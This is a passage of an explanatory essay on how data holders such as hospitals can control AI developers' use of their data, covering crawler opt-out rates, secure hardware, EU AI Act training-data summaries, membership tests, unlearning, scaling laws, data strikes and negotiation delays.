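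All of these are requests that a crawler's operator can ignore. To block a crawler, the hospitals or a network company such as Cloudflare must recognise it and withhold the pages. This fails if the operator disguises the crawler as an ordinary visitor's browser. Requiring a login is safer, but it would make the cases harder for students to find.

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) measured how many sites opt out of AI training and who makes that decision. It covered the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites recorded by Common Crawl, of which 3,445,751 could be reached in October 2026. Only 45,837 of these (1.3%) opted out, ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

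Many of the owners whose sites opted out probably never considered the question. Default settings chosen by a platform or hosting company produced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak list. In the other three countries, the figure was 15% to 20%. Most of the Czech opt-outs came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops, which seems to have switched on a signal against AI training in August or September 2026. Without Shoptet, the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84%. On platforms that opt out by default, 60% to 95% of sites carry the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% where owners must switch it on themselves.

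One platform could therefore help a data strike more than thousands of separate site owners could. But the platform would then hold the bargaining power and could reverse the setting as easily as it introduced it.

The low rates understate how much text is off limits, because popular sites opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as others. The rates also exclude sites that are missing from Common Crawl's records because they block its crawler. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list.

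Blocking Common Crawl matters because a developer whose own crawler obeys a site's opt-out may still find the site's pages in Common Crawl's archive. Among sites that opt out by naming crawlers, only 18% in Hungary and 53% in Poland name Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot.

A site can easily exclude only the leading developers, and between 20% and 42% of the sites that name crawlers list those of a single company. The law may not support selective exclusion. EU copyright law lets anyone mine works they can lawfully read unless the rights holder has reserved that use, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these reservations. Lawenda reports that a court in Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient to reserve that use because it excluded only certain AI crawlers.

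### Control over each prediction

The hospitals can protect their private archive by keeping it offline, but then nobody else benefits from it. If they give it to a developer for training, they can no longer control how the model uses it. *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, a paper from the non-profit OpenMined, calls this "use bundling". An owner must help with every prediction a model ever makes or with none, and most choose none.

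Attribution-based control, which Andrew Trask and OpenMined promote, would separate these uses. Under Trask and Strahm's definition, data owners must be able to control which predictions their data supports, and users must be able to control which sources contribute to the predictions they receive.

One way to meet both conditions is to keep the archive outside the model. When a doctor asks about a shadow on a scan, the system looks up similar cases in the hospitals' archive and passes them to the model along with the question. The hospitals could let doctors but not insurers run these searches, and the doctor could search only hospitals that use the same type of scanner. Another way is to train a separate part of the model on each owner's data, as FlexOlmo does, and switch parts on or off for each request.

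The hospitals would have to trust whoever runs the system to follow their instructions and not to keep the cases it retrieves. They would also control only the separate store or part of the model. If the developer had already trained the shared part on the teaching cases, switching off the hospitals' part would not remove what the shared part had learnt from them.

Trask and Strahm call the technology mature, and some of its components are. They point to RETRO and ATLAS, which look up documents in this way and matched the performance of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, with 25 to 50 times fewer parameters. But they say that engineers still have to assemble the components into a working system, and they want the US government to fund this as it once funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Attribution-based control is therefore plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it works across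 thousands of independent owners.

OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* presents the lack of ABC as one cause of concentrated power. ABC could also give the leading developers more data, but hospitals that shared data this way could at least disconnect a developer later, which they could not do after selling it a copy of the data.

### Hardware that runs only approved programs

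Secure hardware reduces the need to trust the company that runs the computer. Suppose that a developer wants to train a model on the private archive in its own data centre:

1. The hospitals and the developer agree on a training program and calculate its fingerprint, a number that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The developer loads the program into an enclave, a part of the chip that even the computer's owner cannot inspect.
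3. The chip calculates the fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The hospitals check the signature and the fingerprint, and only then send the key that decrypts the scans.
5. The program trains the model inside the enclave and releases only the results that both sides agreed on.

The hospitals must still trust the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could sign a false fingerprint and receive the scans. The approved program must also be safe, because releasing a model that has memorised some of the scans would leak data even if the hardware worked correctly.

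Companies can already buy AI chips with this feature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that rival governments could use it to test each other's models without revealing secrets. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The hospitals face less capable attackers, but a leading developer that owned the data centre would have physical access to the chips and plenty of expertise.

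Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip, because it lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. However, *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) reports that the large amount of computation it requires limits its use in language models. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, likewise consider such methods either too expensive for normal use or confined to certain models and providers. Trask and Strahm write that privacy technologies of this kind add only about as much computation as the encryption on ordinary websites, which may be true of enclaves but is contradicted by both papers for homomorphic encryption.

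### Prompts without a customer's name

Many customers want to use a leading model without letting its developer build a profile of them. A business like the employment law firm in the earlier example can use unlinkable inference, which sends prompts through an intermediary that removes the firm's name, account and IP address. The developer can read each prompt but cannot see who sent it.

This works with almost any model, and several companies already sell it. Two doctoral students created a standalone version, OA Chat, and described it in an interview with the browser company Brave. Customers have no proof that the intermediary does not store or sell their prompts, so they have to trust it.

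Pham and colleagues tested whether a developer could recognise customers from their prompts alone. They used more than 175,000 conversations by over 25,000 people and assumed the developer already knew who had written the older ones. A program converted each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and matched each anonymous conversation with the most similar one whose author was known. They set the program so that it wrongly matched 10% of the people who had written none of the known conversations.

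At that setting, the program correctly identified at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the programmers using AI coding tools, compared with at most 10% of general chatbot users. The figure for programmers comes from only about 30 people, so the exact range is uncertain, but people who return to the same project are plausibly easier to recognise. The law firm would probably resemble the programmers, because its drafts keep returning to the same clients and disputes. Rewriting the prompts to hide names and writing style made almost no difference.

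Even perfect anonymity would make it harder for the developer to copy one particular firm, but would not stop it from learning employment law from the drafts. Unless a contract forbade it, the developer could still train on the combined work of all such firms.

### What developers must disclose

To check what data an existing model was trained on, data holders can start with what its developer has published. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, this requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) describes the three parts of the official template. The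 first covers the developer and the model. The second lists the sources of data, including private datasets, crawled websites, users' data and text generated by other models. The third covers how the developer respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The leading developers at first ignored the EU AI Act's duty to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could not find a summary from any of them (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). The European Commission's AI Office could not enforce the rule until 2 August, when it gained the power to demand documents, test models and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Later that month it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summaries, according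 to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Enforcement had a visible effect. The research group AIAL had found 39 summaries by early August. By the start of December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, along with 46 models that it believed still needed one. All the leading American developers had published summaries for some of their models:

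| Developer | Models with a summary | Models without one | Grades of the first model listed (transparency, usefulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and others | GPT-5.6 Sol, Sora 2 and others | C+, D+ |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and others | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and others | C, D+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 4 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, Veo 3.1 and others | C+, C |
| Meta | Muse Spark, Muse Image, Muse Glimmer | None listed | C, D+ |
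| xAI | Grok 4.5, Grok Voice | None listed | C, C |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | None listed | D+, D+ |
| IBM | None found | Granite 4.2 and others | No grade |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus, Apertus v1.5 | None listed | A, A+ |

The grades are AIAL's own, but they reflect clear omissions. In August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers said they used Common Crawl but did not say which version. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly copying its users' comments, yet Anthropic's summary gave no information about the sites it had copied. The hospitals would therefore be unlikely to learn from a summary whether a developer had used their teaching cases.

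*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that such rules often miss their aims because lawmakers pay too little attention to research on which disclosures work. Unlike many general rules, though, this one does not seem to favour the largest companies. Small open-source teams have published the best summaries, so the cost of producing one cannot be very high.

### Testing whether a model used a dataset

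The hospitals can also examine the model. A language model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than similar text it wasn't trained on, so a tester can measure how well the model predicts each of the 10,000 reports and flag those it predicts suspiciously well.

Tests on single records are unreliable. Suppose that the developer used 5% of the reports, and that the test catches 10% of the reports it used but also wrongly flags 1% of those it did not. The developer used 500 reports, of which the test flags 50. It also flags 95 of the other 9,500. Only 50 of the 145 flagged reports were really in the training data, so the probability that a flagged report was used is

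50 / (50 + 95) ≈ 34%

No court would accept a flag from this test as proof that the developer used one patient's record. But testing many records together can show that the developer used some of them. If it had used none, the test would have flagged about 100 of the 10,000 reports by mistake, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 20 or 30. A count of 145 would therefore be very strong evidence that the developer used some of the reports, though the hospitals could not tell which ones. With only 100 reports, the expected number of flags would be 1.45 instead of 1, a difference that could not be distinguished from chance. Unauthorized use is therefore easier to detect in a pool of data than in a single holder's records.

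This reasoning depends on knowing the rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 1.45%, the test would also flag 145 reports for a developer that had used none of them. The assumed rate can easily be wrong, because standard phrases may make some reports predictable even to a model that was not trained on them.

The hospitals could avoid this problem by writing two equally good versions of 1,000 reports, tossing a coin to decide which version of each to publish, and keeping the other secret. If a model was not trained on the published reports, the published version should be more predictable to it in about 500 cases. The probability of reaching 560 or more by chance is less than one in 10,000. The test requires access to the model's word probabilities, which developers of proprietary models often withhold, so the hospitals might need a regulator's help.

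### Proving what went into a model

Developers could prove which data they used by saving regular snapshots of the model during training and recording the data used between them. An inspector could then choose a stretch of training at random, repeat it with the recorded data and check that the result matches the next snapshot. Small differences between chips make an exact match unlikely, so the inspector would have to accept a close one.

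An inspector could easily miss a small private dataset. If a developer hid the teaching cases in one of every 1,000 stretches of training, an inspector who repeated 100 of them would have only about a 10% chance of finding one that contained the cases. To reach 95%, the inspector would have to repeat almost 3,000. A developer could also have another model rewrite the cases, then truthfully declare the rewritten text as its training data.

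Inspectors would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also describe how a data centre's operator could account for all of its chips' computing time, to show that none was left for a secret training run. In 2024 they judged that most such methods needed years of further research. They were more confident about interviews and whistleblower programmes, and asking employees who know where a dataset came from may be the cheapest way to check.

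### Removing data from a trained model

If the hospitals prove that a developer trained a model on their cases, they will want the developer to remove those cases from the model. The only certain method is to retrain the model without them, which is far too expensive for a leading model. Researchers in machine unlearning are looking for cheaper methods.

To make records easier to remove, a developer can divide the training data into, say, 100 parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' predictions. Each record is used to train only one model, so removing it means retraining only that model. But if 100 patients ask for removal at once, and each has one record in a randomly assigned part, the developer will have to retrain about 63 of the models. Separate models also learn less from the data than a single large one.

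A second approach is to adjust the finished model, for example by training it to predict the teaching cases badly while still predicting other text well. This costs little, but it may hide the knowledge without removing it, and brief further training on related material can bring some of it back. An outsider also cannot easily distinguish a model that no longer contains the cases from one trained not to repeat them, so regulators cannot yet rely on unlearning to carry out a deletion order. If the developer had released an open-weight model, unlearning would not affect the copies that others had already downloaded.

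### Data compared with computing power

Because data is so hard to follow, many researchers would rather control the chips that process it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare the two on four properties that make an input easy to govern:

| Property | Computing power | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability: others can notice who has it | High | Low |
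| Excludability: a holder can keep others from using it | High | Medium |
| Quantifiability: others can measure how much there is | High | Medium |
| Concentrated supply: it comes from few sources | High | Low |

Data is harder to control than AI chips. A group of 20,000 leading AI chips used more than 25 megawatts of electricity in 2024, as much as a small town, and filled a large building, while the data for a leading model fits on a few dozen hard drives. A chip can do only a limited amount of work at a time, and its owner can disconnect anyone who misuses it. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most advanced chips, whereas almost everyone in the world produces data.

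Controlling chips could itself concentrate power, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, because whoever decided who may use them would gain great influence. Limits on data leave thousands of separate holders to decide who may use their data. But these limits are less effective than chip controls against developers willing to break the law, so they could put law-abiding developers at a disadvantage.

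These ratings describe data in general, but some private datasets are much easier to control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies companies' own data as excludable but people's browsing and location records as only partly so. Many companies hold copies of those records, and missing ones can be partly inferred from other people's. The best exceptions are datasets that one or a few holders have never released and that others could not easily recreate, including drug companies' records of failed compounds, a country's records of a rare disease, and decades of scans linked to patients' later outcomes. Such a dataset would rate high on excludability and concentrated supply on Sastry and colleagues' scale, although outsiders would still find its theft hard to detect.

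A single release can end this advantage permanently. When the hospitals ask for a dataset back, the recipient can return or delete one copy and keep another, and no inspection can prove that no copies remain. Every model trained on the data also retains some of the data's value after the files are gone.

Holders of data that quickly goes out of date keep more leverage after sharing it. Delivery riders cannot recall last year's trip records, but they can stop supplying new ones, which a developer planning today's routes will soon miss. A hospital archive keeps its value for much longer, so hospitals that are unsure about a developer have good reason to begin with supervised use on secure hardware and decide later whether to release the data, since a release cannot be reversed.

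## How withheld data affects model quality and the speed of development

Hospitals that withhold their archive from a leading developer gain bargaining power only if the developer's models are worse without it or take longer to build. The same loss of quality or delay also harms the people who would have used the better models.

The developer's loss and society's loss can still differ greatly. Patients may lose little if the hospitals train their own model, even though the developer loses a market. If nobody uses the archive, patients lose the whole benefit, while a developer with many other products may be barely affected. Withholding data limits the developer most, relative to the harm to society, when the developer badly needs the data and someone else puts it to use.

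### What a pool gains and what a strike costs

Each addition to a dataset improves a model by less than the one before. Jones and Tonetti, whose economic model favoured wide sharing, also collected five estimates of this effect from image recognition. On average, the error was proportional to

M^(−0.082)

where M is the amount of data. If ten hospitals with equal archives pool their scans, each can train on ten times as much data as before. Its error is then multiplied by 10^(−0.082), or 0.83, a cut of about 17%. A thousand equal members would cut the error by about 43%, and a doubling of the data cuts it by about 5.5%.

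If a developer already has all ten archives and one hospital withdraws, the developer's error rises by only 0.9% under the same formula. If five withdraw, it rises by 5.9%. Because each additional archive reduces error by less than the one before, even a small pool is worthwhile, but a small strike has little effect.

The exponent of 0.082 is only an illustration. The five estimates ranged from 0.033 to 0.143, so ten hospitals might cut their error by 7% to 28%. The estimates also come from studies published in 2017 or earlier, and they don't account for the error that would remain with unlimited data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) points out that omitting that error can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

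More recent estimates are higher. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponent for language models is about one third. The exponent is 0.28 in the formula that Kasy reproduces and 0.37 in a later analysis of the same experiments. In biology, *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.57 for a model that learns from measurements of individual cells.

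| Field | Exponent | Cut from doubling the data | Cut from ten equal members | Cut from a thousand equal members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (whole error) | 0.082 | 5.5% | 17% | 43% |
| Text (only the error due to limited data) | 0.33 | 21% | 54% | 90% |
| Single cells (only the error due to limited data) | 0.57 | 33% | 73% | 98% |

The last two rows look much better partly because they leave out error that more data cannot remove. Suppose a language model's error is 2, of which 0.3 is due to limited data. Ten times as much data would cut that 0.3 by 54%, to 0.14, but the total error by only 8%.

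In the biological research, extra computing power helped more, at the sizes tested, when it was used to train on data from more cells than when it was used to train a larger model. In such a field, a company with plenty of chips has good reason to bargain with whoever holds the data.

### Training without data whose owners object

Formulas like these treat all data as equally useful. Researchers have to train models with and without particular owners' data to find out what a developer loses when those owners refuse. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, did this for websites that block AI crawlers and called the difference in performance the data compliance gap.

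One study started with a large collection of educational web pages and removed every site that was blocking at least one of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025. This cut the text by 8%. The study then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full collection and one from the reduced collection. Across ten tests of general knowledge and language, the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5 and the model trained on the reduced collection averaged 42.8.

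The compliant model's small lead comes from a single test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where it scored 57.5 and the other model scored 52.2. On the remaining nine tests, it averaged 41.1 and the other model 41.4. With or without the pronoun test, the gap in general knowledge is close to zero. The compliant model did somewhat worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead it.

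Fan and colleagues then also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut the text by about another 4%. The average score hardly changed, at 42.6, and the model did no worse on questions about politics and recent changes in the world. One reason is that other sites republish the news. After the researchers removed the New York Times, 0.267% of the remaining documents still shared a 50-word passage with it, compared with 0.354% before. A publisher has little bargaining power if its articles are widely copied online.

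Medicine was different. Fan and colleagues took a compliant model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more. In some versions, they put back the text of major sites in one field that had opted out:

| Text put back | Questions on biomedical research | Facts about health and science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| News | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| Medicine | 63.0 | 46.9 |
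| Mathematics and science | 61.6 | 45.6 |

Medical text raised the scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points. Part of these gains may be chance, since adding mathematics and science also raised the second score by 1.1 points. In a shorter experiment, medical text did not improve answers on biomedical research. The results suggest that withholding medical text causes a real but small loss of performance in medicine.

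The loss might be greater for leading models. Fan and colleagues note that larger models memorise more of their training text, so excluding some of it may affect them more. The study also concerned public websites, many of which have close substitutes. No other site has copied the hospitals' private archive, so a gap near zero for web pages is weak evidence of what a developer would lose without the archive.

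### Training on openly licensed text alone

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) used a much stricter rule. They included only text that was in the public domain or that its owner had released under an open licence. This still gave them 8 terabytes of research papers, government documents, code, old books and other material. They used it to train Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens.

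Comma beat older models of the same size and training length, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at programming and academic subjects but worse at common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that its training data contained too little about hobbies, sports and people's daily lives, because few personal blogs carry an open licence.

Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, did better on most tests after training on 36 trillion tokens. Far less openly licensed text is available. When Kandpal and colleagues trained a second version of Comma on 2 trillion tokens, they already had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. The main drawback of the rule is therefore how much text it excludes, and this drawback grows as developers train for longer. According to *Anchored Decoding* (2026), TinyComma 1.8B, a smaller model from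 the same collection, also led comparable models that avoid unlicensed text but trailed those that use it.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) provides a more current comparison. The Swiss public institutions that develop Apertus exclude all pages from any site that has opted out, even pages that date from before the opt-out. On six tests of general language understanding, the basic version with 70 billion parameters averaged 69.8, while Qwen3.5, with only 27 billion, averaged 73.3. Nearly all of this gap comes from one test of common sense. Without it, Apertus averages 70.3 and Qwen3.5 averages 70.5. The two models differ in much besides their treatment of opt-outs, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of respecting them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models generally still trail other open-weight models.

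Their work also shows that it matters greatly how owners who have stated no preference are treated. They lost about 2% of a large collection of web pages with images when they removed known opt-outs, but would have lost about 96% if they had kept only sites whose preferences they had on record. A law that treated silence as refusal would therefore give data holders far more bargaining power than today's opt-outs do, but it would also hurt developers of every size far more.

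### From bulk text to scarce data

When Nicholas Vincent and others first simulated data strikes in 2019, they studied recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on users' ratings and habits. Large language models are harder to strike against because, as Vincent's 2026 essay *Back to the basics of data leverage* explains, each person supplies a far smaller share of the training data. With a scaling exponent of one third, a strike that removed 10% of a developer's text would raise the error due to limited data by about 4%. Strikers would have to remove almost 90% of the text to double that error.

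People can do more by giving their data to a competitor, which Vincent calls conscious data contribution. Suppose a leading developer has 100 units of data, a small one has 1, and users move 20 units from the leader to the small developer. The leader's error due to limited data rises by 8%, while the small developer's falls by 64%. The small developer gains even if the leader keeps copies of everything. Vincent adds that moving data is easier than it used to be, because people can export their chatbot conversations as ordinary text. QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI in early 2026, claimed 1.5 million participants.

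Vincent also expects small groups of experts to gain bargaining power as developers apply general models to more specialised work. In some fields, only about ten people may be able to produce good examples or judge a model's answers. If they all refuse to help, the developer cannot replace their contributions with more text from the web.

A shortage of data can hold back a specialised model, such as one trained on medical records. *Exploring Scaling Laws for EHR Foundation Models* (2025) used a public database of hospital records covering a few hundred thousand patients. Larger models made better predictions up to 28 million parameters, beyond which there was too little data for them to improve much further.

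A far larger pool raised this limit. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek et al., 2025) describes Comet, a set of models trained on the records of 118 million patients from Cosmos, a pool to which 310 American health systems contribute. The largest model has 1 billion parameters and predicts a patient's next diagnosis, test result or hospital visit. Across 78 tasks, it mostly matched or beat models built for each task separately, and most of its scores were still improving with further training.

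Comet also needed little computing power. Its largest training run took about 1.4 × 10^22 operations, roughly one seven-thousandth of the 10^26 that the largest runs of 2025 probably exceeded. The obstacle for a competitor is getting the records, which only health systems that contribute to Cosmos may use. Epic, a large supplier of medical record software, runs Cosmos under a council that the participants elect. Cosmos pools the records of many hospitals, but it also makes them more dependent on one company. Waxler and colleagues did not compare Comet with the leading general models, so their results do not show how much a leading developer would gain from the records.

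Private test data can give its holder power with even fewer records. Suppose the hospitals have 500 difficult scans with confirmed diagnoses. By the image-recognition formula, adding them to a million other training scans would reduce a model's error by about 0.004%. But if a model read 80% of the 500 correctly, the hospitals could estimate its true accuracy on such cases to within about 3.5 percentage points. That is enough to tell a good model from a mediocre one, and the developer may have no other reliable way to do so.

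Withholding test data can be dangerous, because a developer might release a medical model without knowing where it fails. Hospitals can avoid this by testing the model on their private scans themselves and giving the developer only the scores. They could still charge for the testing or refuse to endorse a model that did badly.

### Repeating, inventing and buying data

The cheapest substitute for data a developer cannot get is to reuse the data it already has. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a language model can be trained on the same text about four times with almost as much benefit as from fresh text. Further passes help less, but remain worthwhile until about the sixteenth. Waxler and colleagues also trained their largest model for about eleven passes over the medical records.

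This limits what a data cooperative can charge. If it set a price per record, a developer could buy a quarter of the records and train on each four times. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, calculates that the best plan uses fewer records and repeats them more as data becomes more expensive. A cooperative would do better to sell access to the whole pool for a share of the developer's revenue.

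Liu and Gore go further, suggesting that once a dataset is large and varied enough, pre-training depends more on the number of training steps than on the amount of new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, they find that repeating data eventually makes a model worse, because the model starts to fit the peculiarities of its examples. A stronger version of a standard training technique reduced this effect by about 70%. Developers can therefore get more out of the same data than they once could, but repetition can't teach a model about a rare disease that its data doesn't include.

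Synthetic data, which another model generates, can add variety. For example, the model can rewrite a textbook as questions and answers or explain a solution step by step. But if that model learned from text whose owners refused permission, its output can pass on the value of that text. Kandpal and colleagues excluded such data for this reason. Xu and colleagues allowed some of it and used Alibaba's Qwen models to judge Apertus's answers. The finished Apertus models therefore do not show what a developer could achieve entirely without data from owners who object.

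Synthetic data is less useful when the missing facts do not appear in any public writing. A model can generate many plausible mammograms, but they cannot reveal a link between a faint shadow and a later cancer if that link was not in the model's training data.

A developer can also pay people to write the training data it needs. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying everyone who wrote the text used in pre-training would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. Fine-tuning needs far fewer examples. If specialists charged £200 per example, 10,000 examples would cost £2 million, which a leading developer could afford much more easily than a group of small hospitals. But experts can supply only their judgement. A radiologist can describe a scan but can't tell from it what happened to the patient five years later.

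A developer could get closer to the private data itself by asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs. A former employee of the employment law firm might still have hundreds of its settlement letters. These would show how the firm handles actual disputes better than invented examples, which rely on the contractor's memory. But the letters usually belong to the firm or its clients, and removing the names would not make them the contractor's to sell. This substitute works only if somebody breaks the limit on sharing the firm's data, so the firm needs to control what departing staff take as well as what its software sends to the developer.

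All these substitutes require money or computing power, and the leading developers have the most of both. A limit on one kind of data could therefore do more harm to a start-up that cannot pay for substitutes than to the company it was meant to restrain.

### Fields where a computer can check the answer

Reinforcement learning can replace human examples almost entirely when software can check the answers. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues used about 16,000 mathematics problems with known answers from a public collection. At each of 200 training steps, the model attempted 64 problems eight times each. A program marked all 102,400 attempts, so nobody had to write solutions for the model to copy.

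The mathematical results of 2026 show how far AI can go in fields of this kind. In November, for example, a research system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run. The Quantum Insider reported that the proof checker Lean had certified the proof. Mathematicians publish most of their work, and a proof checker costs little to run, so withholding private data would do little to slow such research. The same is partly true of programming, where developers can test whether code works. Private data may still have contributed to the proof, however, since the system used an unreleased Anthropic model.

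Lean, a software tool, can check a mathematical proof, but checking a model's answer in medicine often requires private data. If a model calls a shadow on a scan harmless, a developer can confirm that only by learning whether the patient later developed cancer. Hospitals have those records and can withhold them, and a developer that wanted to collect its own would have to wait years.

Law has no equally clear check. A court's decision shows who won a case, but most settlements are confidential, and a lawyer who got a poor result may still have given good advice. Industry falls in between. A manufacturer can test whether a new alloy rusts, but each test takes time and materials, and past results belong to the company that ran the tests. AI could reduce the number of tests by choosing them better.

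Better general reasoning may also help models in all these fields. A system that can prove new theorems might learn more from a hundred medical cases than an older one could from ten thousand. If so, developers would need less private data, and the hospitals would have less bargaining power even though their records were still useful. The mathematical results don't settle whether this will happen, because a patient's scan, unlike a proof, doesn't contain everything needed to judge it.

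### How withheld data affects speed

A developer that loses access to data may still reach the same model quality later. Limits on data can slow progress generally or in one field, or delay a project while the parties negotiate. Each kind of delay burdens different people, though some of them want the delay.

No published experiment has measured how much limits on private data slow the leading models. The closest evidence is the near-zero compliance gap, which suggests that opt-outs had hardly slowed general models by January 2025. The delay caused by losing data would depend on how fast a developer's total grows. A developer that loses 8% of its data but increases its total by 50% a year makes up the loss in about two and a half months. At 10% a year, it needs more than ten months.

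Slow growth in data may become more common. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) observes that text on the web grows roughly linearly while the computing power used to train AI grows exponentially, and concludes that data will be the bottleneck. If Liu and Gore are right that developers can keep learning from the data they have, the same loss of data would delay them much less.

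Slower progress across the field would hurt people who would soon benefit from better models, but some people want it because they think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. It would help small groups catch up only if they weren't delayed as well. A limit that set every developer back by three months would leave open-weight models as far behind as before, and it could widen the gap if their makers had less money to spend on substitutes for the withheld data.

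Researchers have better evidence about single fields. The small biomedical losses in the compliance study and the early ceiling on models of hospital records both suggest that medicine would advance more slowly without access to its specialised data. Neither study measured how long the delay would be. If nobody used the withheld records, the delay would harm patients. If hospitals pooled them instead, as the drug companies did with their protein structures, medicine could advance faster than before while the leading developers fell behind in that field.

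The delay from negotiation has been studied the least, and none of the experiments described here measured it. It could easily be the longest. Suppose a developer needs agreements with 50 hospitals, and each has a 95% chance of signing within six months. If the hospitals decide independently, the chance that all 50 sign in that time is only about 8%. A developer that can manage with 45 could probably start on time, but a researcher who studies a rare disease may need all 50. A cooperative that negotiates for every hospital would replace the 50 agreements with one, although its members would first have to agree among themselves.

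Data holders may also delay on purpose to get better terms. A developer whose lead is only a few months loses a lot by waiting, while a hospital archive keeps most of its value from year to year. Hospitals can therefore hold out, but patients cannot always wait that long. If the hospitals began training their own model during the negotiations, they would shorten patients' wait and have an alternative if the talks failed.
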